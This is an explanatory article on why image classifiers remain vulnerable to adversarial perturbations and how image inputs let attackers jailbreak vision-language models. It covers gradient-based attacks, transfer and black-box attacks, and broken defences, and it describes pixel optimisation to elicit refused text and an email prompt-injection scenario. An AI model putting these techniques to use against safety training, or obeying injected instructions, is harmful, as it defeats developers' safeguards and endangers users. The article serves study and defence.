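# Why image classifiers are still not robust to adversarial attack, and why image inputs make jailbreaks harder to prevent

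## Images as numbers, and what an attack on a vision model is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image recognition, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. A neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker shifts the pixel values a little, and the network then gives it a different label. Researchers first reported such images for neural networks in 2013. A conservative estimate in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) put the literature at more than 8,000 papers by 2024, yet in 2025 *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, still described even the simplest version of the problem as largely unsolved.

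By 2023, developers had begun to add image inputs to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that an altered picture could make such a model write text its developers had trained it not to write.

### Pixels, loss and gradient

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size for classifiers, is therefore a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The order of the list is a convention. For pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* puts the 1,024 red values first, row by row, then the green values, then the blue. Such a list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension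 for each number, and changing the picture moves the point.

An image classifier is a function f that takes this vector x and returns one score for each class it can recognise. The class with the highest score is its answer. The classifier computes these scores through layers of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers set the weights using a loss, L(f(x), y), which measures how wrong the output is when the correct label is y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which turns the scores into probabilities and takes minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

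Training lowers the loss with the help of its gradient. For every weight, the computer works out how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Nothing in the calculus ties this procedure to the weights. Hold them fixed, let the pixels vary instead, and the same computation yields the input gradient, which has one entry for every pixel value: 150,528 entries for the picture above. A positive entry means that the loss rises when that value goes up, a negative entry that the loss rises when the value goes down, and the size of the entry is the rate. For a small change δ to the image,

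L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where g is the input gradient and n the number of pixel values. An attacker who has g knows which way to push every pixel value so that the network's error grows.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) surveyed papers that proposed defences and found that well over fifty of them used the same set of rules, often without stating them. Under these rules, the attacker receives an image x from the test data and looks for the change δ that maximises the loss L(f(x + δ), y), where f is the model and y is the correct label, while keeping the size of δ within a limit ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the best-known search method, takes repeated gradient steps and brings δ back within the limit after any step that exceeds it.

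### What a budget of 8/255 allows

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and it is meaningful only with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Most work uses one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ.

Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so one step in the image file becomes 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight steps, about 3 per cent of the range. A pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200 can become 128, 56 and 208, but its red value cannot reach 129. The attacker can change every pixel at once, each in a different direction. A value at least eight steps from either end of the scale has 17 permitted settings, so a picture with 3,072 such values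 has 17 to the power of 3,072 permitted variants, a number with 3,780 digits.

An ℓ2 limit applies to the length of the whole change, not to each value separately. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, sets it at 0.5 for the same small pictures. This allows an attacker to shift a single pixel value by 127 steps, half the range, or all 3,072 values by little more than two steps each. A change that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. So neither set of permitted changes contains the other, and a classifier that withstands one kind of attack may fail against the other.

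The small pictures come from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour, in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). The other standard collection is ImageNet. In research on classifiers, the name normally means the subset described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), which has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. The images are photographs from Flickr and image search engines. Paid workers checked the labels, and an image entered the collection only if several of them agreed on it. Some classes are very close to each other, including 120 breeds of dog, so a classifier may confuse two terriers on ImageNet, while an error on CIFAR-10 is more likely to be something like mistaking a truck for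 a ship. RobustBench halves the ℓ∞ budget to 4/255 for ImageNet. All these limits rest on a judgement that no change within them alters what the picture shows.

### Two accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under attack within the budget. Strictly defined, robust accuracy counts an image only if the classifier labels every permitted variant of it correctly.

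Nobody can test every possible change to an image. Croce and colleagues note that computing a classifier's exact accuracy under the worst of these changes is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known and probably none exists. An attack searches for a fault directly, because random sampling is unlikely to find a rare one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the fault.

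Published robust accuracies are upper bounds, because they report the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attacks the testers have. A better attack can lower this figure but never raise it. In 2021, the top classifier in the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 92.23 per cent and a robust accuracy of 66.58 per cent against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its developers had added another attack, which lowered the robust accuracy to 66.56 per cent. The small difference is somewhat reassuring, but both figures could still be above the true value. A mathematical proof gives a lower bound, the share of images for which it shows that no permitted change can succeed, but this bound is often well below the true value.

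### What the attacker knows and wants

Robust accuracy is also measured under a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose, such as "dog" for a particular photo of a cat. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's weights and can compute the input gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers or has no access at all. Some black-box attackers see a probability for every class, others see only the predicted label, and the model's owner may limit the number of queries.

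Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption that an attacker has white-box access, even though companies seldom publish the weights of their best models. They draw on Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A defence that survives white-box attack will also survive black-box attack, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

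The attacker must also keep to the threat model. If a defence claims to withstand ℓ2 changes up to a length of 1.5, an attacker who succeeds with a larger change has learned something about how useful the defence is but has not refuted the claim.

### Why small changes became the standard test

Few real attackers need their changes to be invisible. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to make a change that nobody could see, and did not find a convincing case. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers do not mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down without knowing anything about machine learning, and a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The norms are also poor measures of what people see. Hardly anyone will notice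 if a whole picture shifts sideways by one pixel, though for most pictures the change is large in every norm. Two altered pictures can be at the same ℓ2 distance from an original even though one looks almost untouched and the other plainly damaged.

Carlini and colleagues, whose co-authors include Ian Goodfellow, also a co-author of that critique, accept most of it. They call the norm-bounded threat model highly limited, but keep it because it is exact. Anyone can calculate whether an attack stayed within the permitted size of change, so two defences can be compared by the same rule. Under a looser rule ("the picture must still look the same to a person"), every disputed result would need a panel of viewers. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* makes the same point more strongly, arguing that nobody can formalise similarity of meaning.

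The second reason is that an attacker who may change a picture freely may also change it slightly, so a classifier that fails against small changes fails against the freer attacker too. Passing the test is therefore necessary for security but not sufficient, because the freer attacker has other options. It is necessary only if somebody has both the access and the motive to use small changes. Where a cruder method is always easier, a defence against subtle changes may add little security, and Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a stop-sign detector should give up accuracy on ordinary signs to get it. The test is still useful for measuring whether anyone knows how to make a network reliable, because it is about the easiest version of the problem that researchers can state precisely.

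### How a language model takes in a picture

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a finite vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token in the text so far and uses the sequence of vectors to compute the probability of each possible next token. A vision-language model (VLM) also accepts images. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides the usual design into three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use those vectors.

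*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model with one of the simplest ways of connecting an image encoder to a language model. Its encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP's vectors do not fit the language model, so a projection converts them into vectors of the same length as those for words. In LLaVA, the projection is multiplication by a single matrix, W. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how LLaVA divides a picture into 576 patches, turns them into 576 converted vectors, and joins these with the text vectors in one sequence. According to *LLaVA-Mini* (2025), the image vectors often come in the middle of the user's instruction. Other designs keep the image vectors outside the sequence and give the language model extra layers that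 take them as input. Some companies do not disclose their designs.

Liu and colleagues trained the combination in two stages. They first adjusted only W, using 595,000 captioned pictures. They then adjusted W and the language model together, using 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about pictures. They never changed the encoder, so LLaVA inherited CLIP's way of turning pixels into vectors, including any sensitivity to small changes in the image.

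An attacker can change a text input only by swapping whole tokens, because each text position must hold the vector of some token in the vocabulary. An image position can hold any vector that the encoder and projection can produce, and that vector changes gradually as the pixels change. Every step from the pixels to the next-token probabilities is also differentiable. An attacker who has the weights can therefore define a loss on the text of the answer, such as the negative log probability of a chosen sentence, and compute its gradient with respect to the pixels, just as for a classifier.

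### Safety training, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model trained only on Internet text continues whatever text it is given in a similar style, including abuse, and follows instructions badly. Developers correct this with further training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on tasks written as instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Developers use both methods to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. This safety training adjusts the same weights as all other training. It makes the model likely to refuse requests similar to those covered in training, but does not guarantee that it will refuse other harmful requests.

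A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse, and the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker is a third party, who hides instructions in material that the model then follows as if the user had given them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads and writes someone's e-mail, where a message from outside could make it send the owner's correspondence to a stranger. Safety training on harmful content may not prevent this, since the assistant should forward mail when its owner asks. Someone who jailbreaks a model in private doesn't need to hide the attack and can submit a picture of pure noise. A third party may have to keep the user from noticing anything wrong with the picture, in which case a small perturbation budget is a realistic constraint.

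Both differ from image misclassification in how researchers determine whether an attack worked. A program can count misclassified images because each test image has one correct label, but harmful text has no such label. In their 2023 experiments, Carlini and colleagues settled for a list of toxic words and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the word they had targeted. Many later studies used another language model to judge the answers, but Rando and colleagues point out that such judges often count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless. The limits on what an attacker may do are also looser, so an attack can produce harmful text without exposing a new weakness, for example by asking the model to repeat a harmful sentence.

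Rando and colleagues also report the opposing view that jailbreaks might be the simpler problem. A classifier must still be able to give every label when it is correct, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain behaviour in any context. This argument depends on having a definition of that behaviour that a program can check, and nobody has one for most kinds of harmful text.

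## 2013 to 2016: the discovery and the first explanation

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on adversarial examples to work on spam filtering in 2004. Many papers date it from 2014, when deep networks became its main subject, but Biggio and Roli call this a misconception.

A simple spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is too high. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, found that a few well-chosen changes got spam past such filters and left it readable. The best words to change were those with the largest weights. By 2010 defenders were trying to spread the weight over more words, so that a spammer would have to make more changes.

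These filters are linear, so their score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers, which can draw curved boundaries between classes, would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and got only 0.025 per cent of the files past it. They attributed the low rate to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli object that the attack was suited to linear classifiers and too simple to test nonlinear ones.

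Šrndić and Laskov also co-wrote the paper that overturned their guess, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013). Its central idea is that the gradient of a classifier's score shows which inputs to change, however curved the boundary is. The team described each PDF file by counts of the keywords in its structure and let the attacker only add keywords, since removing objects can corrupt a file. With the detectors set to flag 0.5 per cent of harmless files by mistake, five to ten additions got a malicious file past a linear detector almost every time.

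Neural networks at first looked much safer in this test, but only because their score was nearly flat around most malicious files, which left the attack without a gradient to follow. They failed too once the attack included a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones. An attacker without access to the detector did almost as well by training a copy on 100 files that the detector had labelled. The same paper contains an early adversarial image, a handwritten 3 that a linear classifier misclassified as a 7. The attacker's aim was to get past the detector with as much certainty as the limit on changes allowed, not to make the changes invisible.

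### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described a similar attack in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group found it while trying to understand what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's label, and expected the change to affect the background or the shape of the object. Instead, the altered images looked the same as the originals.

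"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) describes a search for small changes that make a classifier mislabel an image. Given an image x and a wrong label l, the goal was to find the change r with the smallest ℓ2 length for which the classifier labels x + r as l and every pixel value stays in range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so the search used a general-purpose optimisation method to find approximate answers. It made AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, label pictures of quite different things "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 pictures, measured as the root mean square of the pixel changes, was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255. The search found a change that caused the wrong label for every image tried, on every network tested.

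Random noise did much less damage. On MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, a distortion of about 0.06, chosen to cause errors, reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51 per cent of them correctly classified.

The most important finding for security was that images altered to fool one network could also fool another, an effect called transfer. An attacker could therefore hope to fool a model without having seen it. The team split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Images altered to defeat a network from one half produced an error rate of only 5.9 per cent on a network from the other half, against 2.4 per cent for random noise of the same size. When the team enlarged the changes to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43 per cent,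 against 2.7 per cent for noise of that size. The enlarged changes produced a 98 per cent error rate on a network that was trained on the same half as the original but had a different number of units.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images might lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability, so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that there is one close to every ordinary image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the comparison with a hypothetical classifier that must tell positive numbers from negative ones and classifies every number correctly unless it is rational. A number drawn at random is practically certain to be irrational, so the classifier would pass any test, even though every test point has rational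 numbers arbitrarily close to it.

This shows that high accuracy and nearby errors can coexist, but not why training would produce such a strange function. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks was the cause, but they had also fooled three linear classifiers, which fits that explanation badly. It is also unclear why two networks trained on different images would have their pockets in the same places.

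### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the guess round and argued that networks are too linear. Their argument begins with a weighted sum. Take the picture from the previous section, with 150,528 pixel values, and a linear classifier whose weights all have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker moves every pixel value by one step of 1/255, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each move adds 0.01/255 to the score, and together they add

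150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the score is the log-odds of one class against another, a shift of 5.9 turns a probability of 5 per cent into one of 95 per cent. Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each move. The contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The aligned change is about 388 times as effective as the random one, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. A network can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still fail on an aligned change too small for people to see.

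Designers of deep networks favour components that are close to linear because these are easy to train, although the network as a whole is not linear. The most common such component, the rectified linear unit, passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the space of images into many regions and is exactly linear inside each.

If a network is nearly linear around an image, one gradient is enough to attack it. In the approximation from the previous section, each pixel value adds its own product gᵢδᵢ to the loss, where g is the input gradient. Within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, that product is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, so the best change is

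δ = ε · sign(g),

and it raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It replaced the long optimisation of 2013 with a single gradient computation.

In their best-known example, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, gave to a photograph of a panda. They used ε = 0.007, which is one step of an 8-bit image file on GoogLeNet's input scale. On the MNIST digits they allowed a far larger change, ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can see this change but can still read the digits easily. A network that normally misclassified fewer than 2 per cent of the digits now misclassified 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

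Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the idea of pockets by moving a digit further and further along the FGSM direction and recording the network's score for each class. The scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over long stretches, so an attacker who has the right direction doesn't need to hit a precise point.

Broad regions also help explain transfer. If networks trained for the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, changing an image in a direction that fools one should fool the others. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a deep network, then gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6 per cent of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near points it has learned, the figure was 54.3 per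 cent. They acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain all the shared errors.

### From curiosity to security problem

Until then, an attacker had to compute a new change for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single patterns that change the labels of most images they are added to. They built each pattern by going through 10,000 ImageNet training images, adding the small adjustment needed to alter each image's label and keeping the total within 10/255 for each pixel value. They then added the finished pattern to the 50,000 validation images, which were not used to make it, and between 77.8 and 93.7 per cent of the labels changed across six networks. A pattern made for one network also worked on the others, though less well. The one for VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on each of the other five.

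If the boundaries around different images ran in unrelated directions, the team estimated that such a pattern would need an ℓ2 length of about 20,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, roughly what random noise needs. Their pattern had a length of 2,000 and changed 85 per cent of labels on the network CaffeNet, while random noise of the same length changed 10 per cent. To find out why, they took many images and computed the smallest change that would move each one across a boundary. Most of these changes lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions changed 38 per cent of labels on new images.

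In all these attacks, the attacker could give the classifier a digital file. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception v3, the network they had attacked. They did not adjust the attack for the printer or the camera. The table gives the share of pictures the network labelled correctly at a budget of 16/255. Each row started from 102 randomly chosen pictures.

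| Attack | Photos of unaltered pictures | Altered files | Photos of altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Repeated small steps | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Repeated small steps towards the least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The simplest attack remained the most effective after its images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks using repeated steps find subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. They also took their photographs indoors from almost straight ahead, which made the test easier for the attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cautions that nobody had tested these printed images at more extreme angles and distances.

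*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) later repeated the experiment and reported a different result. Printing wiped out plain FGSM and PGD changes of up to 16/255, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. Attacks that accounted for the distortion from printing reduced accuracy to zero in many cases. It is therefore doubtful that an ordinary digital attack will survive printing, but printing is no defence against an attacker who plans for it.

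In a small demonstration, Kurakin and colleagues also showed a few of their prints to a phone app that ran a different classifier, and the app mislabelled them. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, measured how well an attack works when the attacker cannot see inside the model. They had three commercial services train classifiers for the researchers' own accounts, and used only the labels that each service returned. They trained a substitute model on these labels and inputs they had generated themselves, then computed adversarial examples on the substitute and relied on them transferring to the hosted classifier. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24 per cent of these examples, Amazon's 96.19 per cent and Google's 88.94 per cent.

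The substitute does not have to be the same kind of model as the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression, a linear method, could both stand in for every type of classifier studied except decision trees. Keeping the weights secret was therefore weak protection for the classifiers of the time. Secrecy protects very large models somewhat better. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that only a handful of companies could afford to train a substitute for a language model as large as GPT-3. But an attacker may not need to train one if a similar model is already public, and later attacks on vision-language models used public models in this way.

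### How well the linear explanation holds up

The linear account predicted several of these results. It implies that simple classifiers are vulnerable too, that an attack can succeed with a single gradient step, and that a harmful direction will work on many images and many models. Universal perturbations are good evidence for the last prediction, but they also show that the account is too simple. In a linear two-class classifier, the shortest route to the boundary has the same direction for every image. In CaffeNet, the shortest routes shared many directions rather than one, and for that one network the team could make several universal patterns that had almost nothing in common.

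Tanay and Griffin dispute the claim that having more inputs makes a classifier easier to attack. Adding inputs increases the shift in score that an attacker can cause, but it increases the unaltered image's score in the same proportion, as long as weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51, and trained a linear classifier on each version to tell 3s from 7s. Making each classifier misclassify 99 per cent of the test digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, this is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

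They also built a linear classification problem that has no adversarial examples. In 100 × 100 pictures, the left half is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights every pixel on the right about equally. If those weights are 1, the score is 0 for a black half and 5,000 for a white one, and the boundary lies at 2,500. Changing every pixel by 1/255 moves the score by less than 20. To cross the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, which would make the class unclear to a person too.

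So the 5.9 in the worked example is dangerous only if the unaltered image's score lies within 5.9 of the boundary. The square-root argument still explains why, in high dimension, aligned changes have so much more effect than noise, but it doesn't explain why trained networks leave so little room between ordinary images and the boundary. Tanay and Griffin's answer is that real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes correctly on the sheet and still tilt so far that it lies close to the sheet. Other researchers later used a geometric principle called isoperimetry to ask whether high dimension makes nearby errors unavoidable.

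The perturbations also look different. The one that fools a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s is plainly visible and resembles an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted, while the one that fools GoogLeNet looks like meaningless fine-grained noise. Showing that linear classifiers can be fooled is therefore limited evidence about why deep networks fail.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear between an image and its FGSM version. The two lay in different linear regions, and the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This refutes the strict form of the assumption. A weaker form remains possible, because neighbouring regions can have similar slopes and FGSM does work. But Kurakin and colleagues' results with larger budgets also fit poorly with linearity. On ImageNet, FGSM roughly halved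 the accuracy of Inception v3 at the smallest budgets and then did little more until ε reached 32/255. In a linear model, a budget sixteen times as large would change the score by sixteen times as much.

### Training on one-step examples

FGSM also made it practical to defend a network by training it on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried this, but each example required a slow optimisation. With FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new examples against the network's current weights throughout training, and they counted the loss on altered and clean images equally. On MNIST, the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, and accuracy on clean images improved slightly. When the new network failed, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4 per cent.

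The test used the same attack as the training, and networks trained this way later failed against attacks that take several steps. One-step training penalises the network on only one altered version of each image, chosen using the gradient at the original image. Training can reduce the loss on that version by curving the loss surface near the image, so that the gradient there no longer points towards the most harmful changes. An attack that recomputes the gradient after every small step can still find those changes. Repeated steps were also more effective against Inception v3 without such training. Its accuracy was 30.4 per cent under FGSM at 8/255 and zero under repeated steps towards the least likely class.

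Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar limit when they retrained a network on ten of their universal patterns. Retraining reduced the share of the network's labels that a newly computed pattern changed from 93.7 to 76.2 per cent, but after another round the share was 80.0 per cent.

For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget, so a classifier trained to withstand FGSM would also withstand slower, multi-step attacks. Deep networks are linear enough for one step to fool them, but they are also nonlinear enough that training on one-step examples doesn't protect them from multi-step attacks. Researchers from 2017 onwards therefore trained on multi-step examples instead.

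## 2016 to 2026: defences proposed and broken

One-step adversarial training stopped the attack its developers tested but failed against stronger ones, and most later defences failed in the same way. Papernot, McDaniel and three co-authors proposed one of the first of these, defensive distillation, which cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

### Defensive distillation

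The method changes the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns the raw class scores Z₁, Z₂, … (called logits) into probabilities. With a temperature T, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / (exp(Z₁/T) + exp(Z₂/T) + …).

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses its probabilities as labels for a second network of the same size. A handwritten 7 might get the label "80 per cent 7, 20 per cent 1". The defender also trains the second network at temperature 100, but sets the temperature to 1 when it classifies new images. The defence's designers hoped that these softer labels would reduce overfitting and so remove the network's blind spots. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

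The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the attacks were failing. Since training divides the logits by 100, the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. On MNIST, the sum of their absolute values rose from an average of 5.8 to 482. The logits stay this large at T = 1, when they are no longer divided by 100. If an ordinary network's logit for the correct class is 10 higher than the next highest, the second class has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005. If the difference is 1,000, the probability is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. A class's probability p changes with its own logit at the rate p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1. An attacker who computes the gradient of the probabilities therefore gets zeros, which don't show how to change the image.

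Defensive distillation had not removed the adversarial examples. Dividing every logit by the same number restores the gradient without changing any label, because the logits keep their order. Carlini and Wagner did this, made two other small changes to an existing attack, and got the label they wanted on 96.4 per cent of the images by changing fewer than 5 per cent of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time on an ordinary network, though they caution that they had tuned it for the distilled one.

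### The Carlini-Wagner attack

A month later the pair published a more general attack, which became a standard test. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, take up Szegedy and colleagues' problem of finding the smallest change δ that gives an image x a chosen label t. The ℓ2 version minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the change and

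f(x′) = max(largest logit of any class other than t − logit of t, −κ).

While another class is ahead, f is the size of its lead over t. With κ = 0, f stops falling once t has caught up, and the attack can then make the change smaller. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until t leads by κ, so the classifier makes the error with more confidence. The constant c sets the balance between f and the size of the change, and the attack searches for the smallest c that works.

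Because f uses logits, the attacker still has a gradient when every probability has rounded to 0 or 1. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the worst needed changes three times as large as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual choice until then. It is nearly flat around the original image and steep near the adversarial one, so no single c works for the whole search.

Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every distilled network and every image they tried, in each of three norms. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average ℓ2 change needed to reach a random target label from 0.33 to 0.60. FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the logits were divided by the temperature T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

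### Ten ways to detect an altered image

Other researchers tried to detect and reject altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Six did much worse than their developers had reported even when the attacker did not know about the detector, because the Carlini-Wagner attack was stronger than those in the original tests. One detector, which read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99 per cent of examples made with simple attacks. Against the stronger attack on CIFAR-10, it caught 81 per cent and wrongly rejected 28 per cent of ordinary images.

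An attacker who has the detector's weights can search for an image that both fools the classifier and passes the detector. One team had trained its network with an extra class for adversarial images, and the network caught 98.5 per cent of those made without knowledge of the defence. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, with changes on average only 10 per cent larger than the original network required. Against such attacks, five of the ten detectors they tested gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data.

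Some detectors relied on a quirk of the test images. One looked for unusual values in the components of an image that normally vary least. It worked on MNIST, where border pixels are almost always black and an ordinary attack changes them. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, altered and unaltered images showed no detectable difference.

The most resistant detector ran the network many times with different units switched off at random and rejected an image if the answers varied. It still caught 60 per cent of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first attack, and if they had stopped there, they would have reported that the defence worked. They then rewrote the attack's loss as an average over many randomised copies of the network and succeeded 98 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be five times as large as those needed without the detector, but they were still invisible.

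Combining detectors did not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks on several combinations, none of which was much harder to beat than its separate parts.

### Gradient masking and its three usual causes

Distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients from the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner looked for gradient masking in nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly under each paper's own threat model.

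**Non-differentiable steps.** Some defences apply an operation with no usable gradient to the image, such as rounding or JPEG compression. If the output looks much like the input, an evaluator can run the real operation but compute the gradient as though it had changed nothing. Otherwise, the evaluator can compute the gradient from a smooth function that behaves similarly. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80 per cent. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30 per cent, less than adversarial training achieved alone.

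If a defence alters each image at random, the gradient from one run is right only for that run. The evaluator therefore averages the gradient over many runs to find a change to the image that works for most of them. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" proposed randomly resizing and padding ImageNet pictures, and dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used averaging to reduce the defence's accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero.

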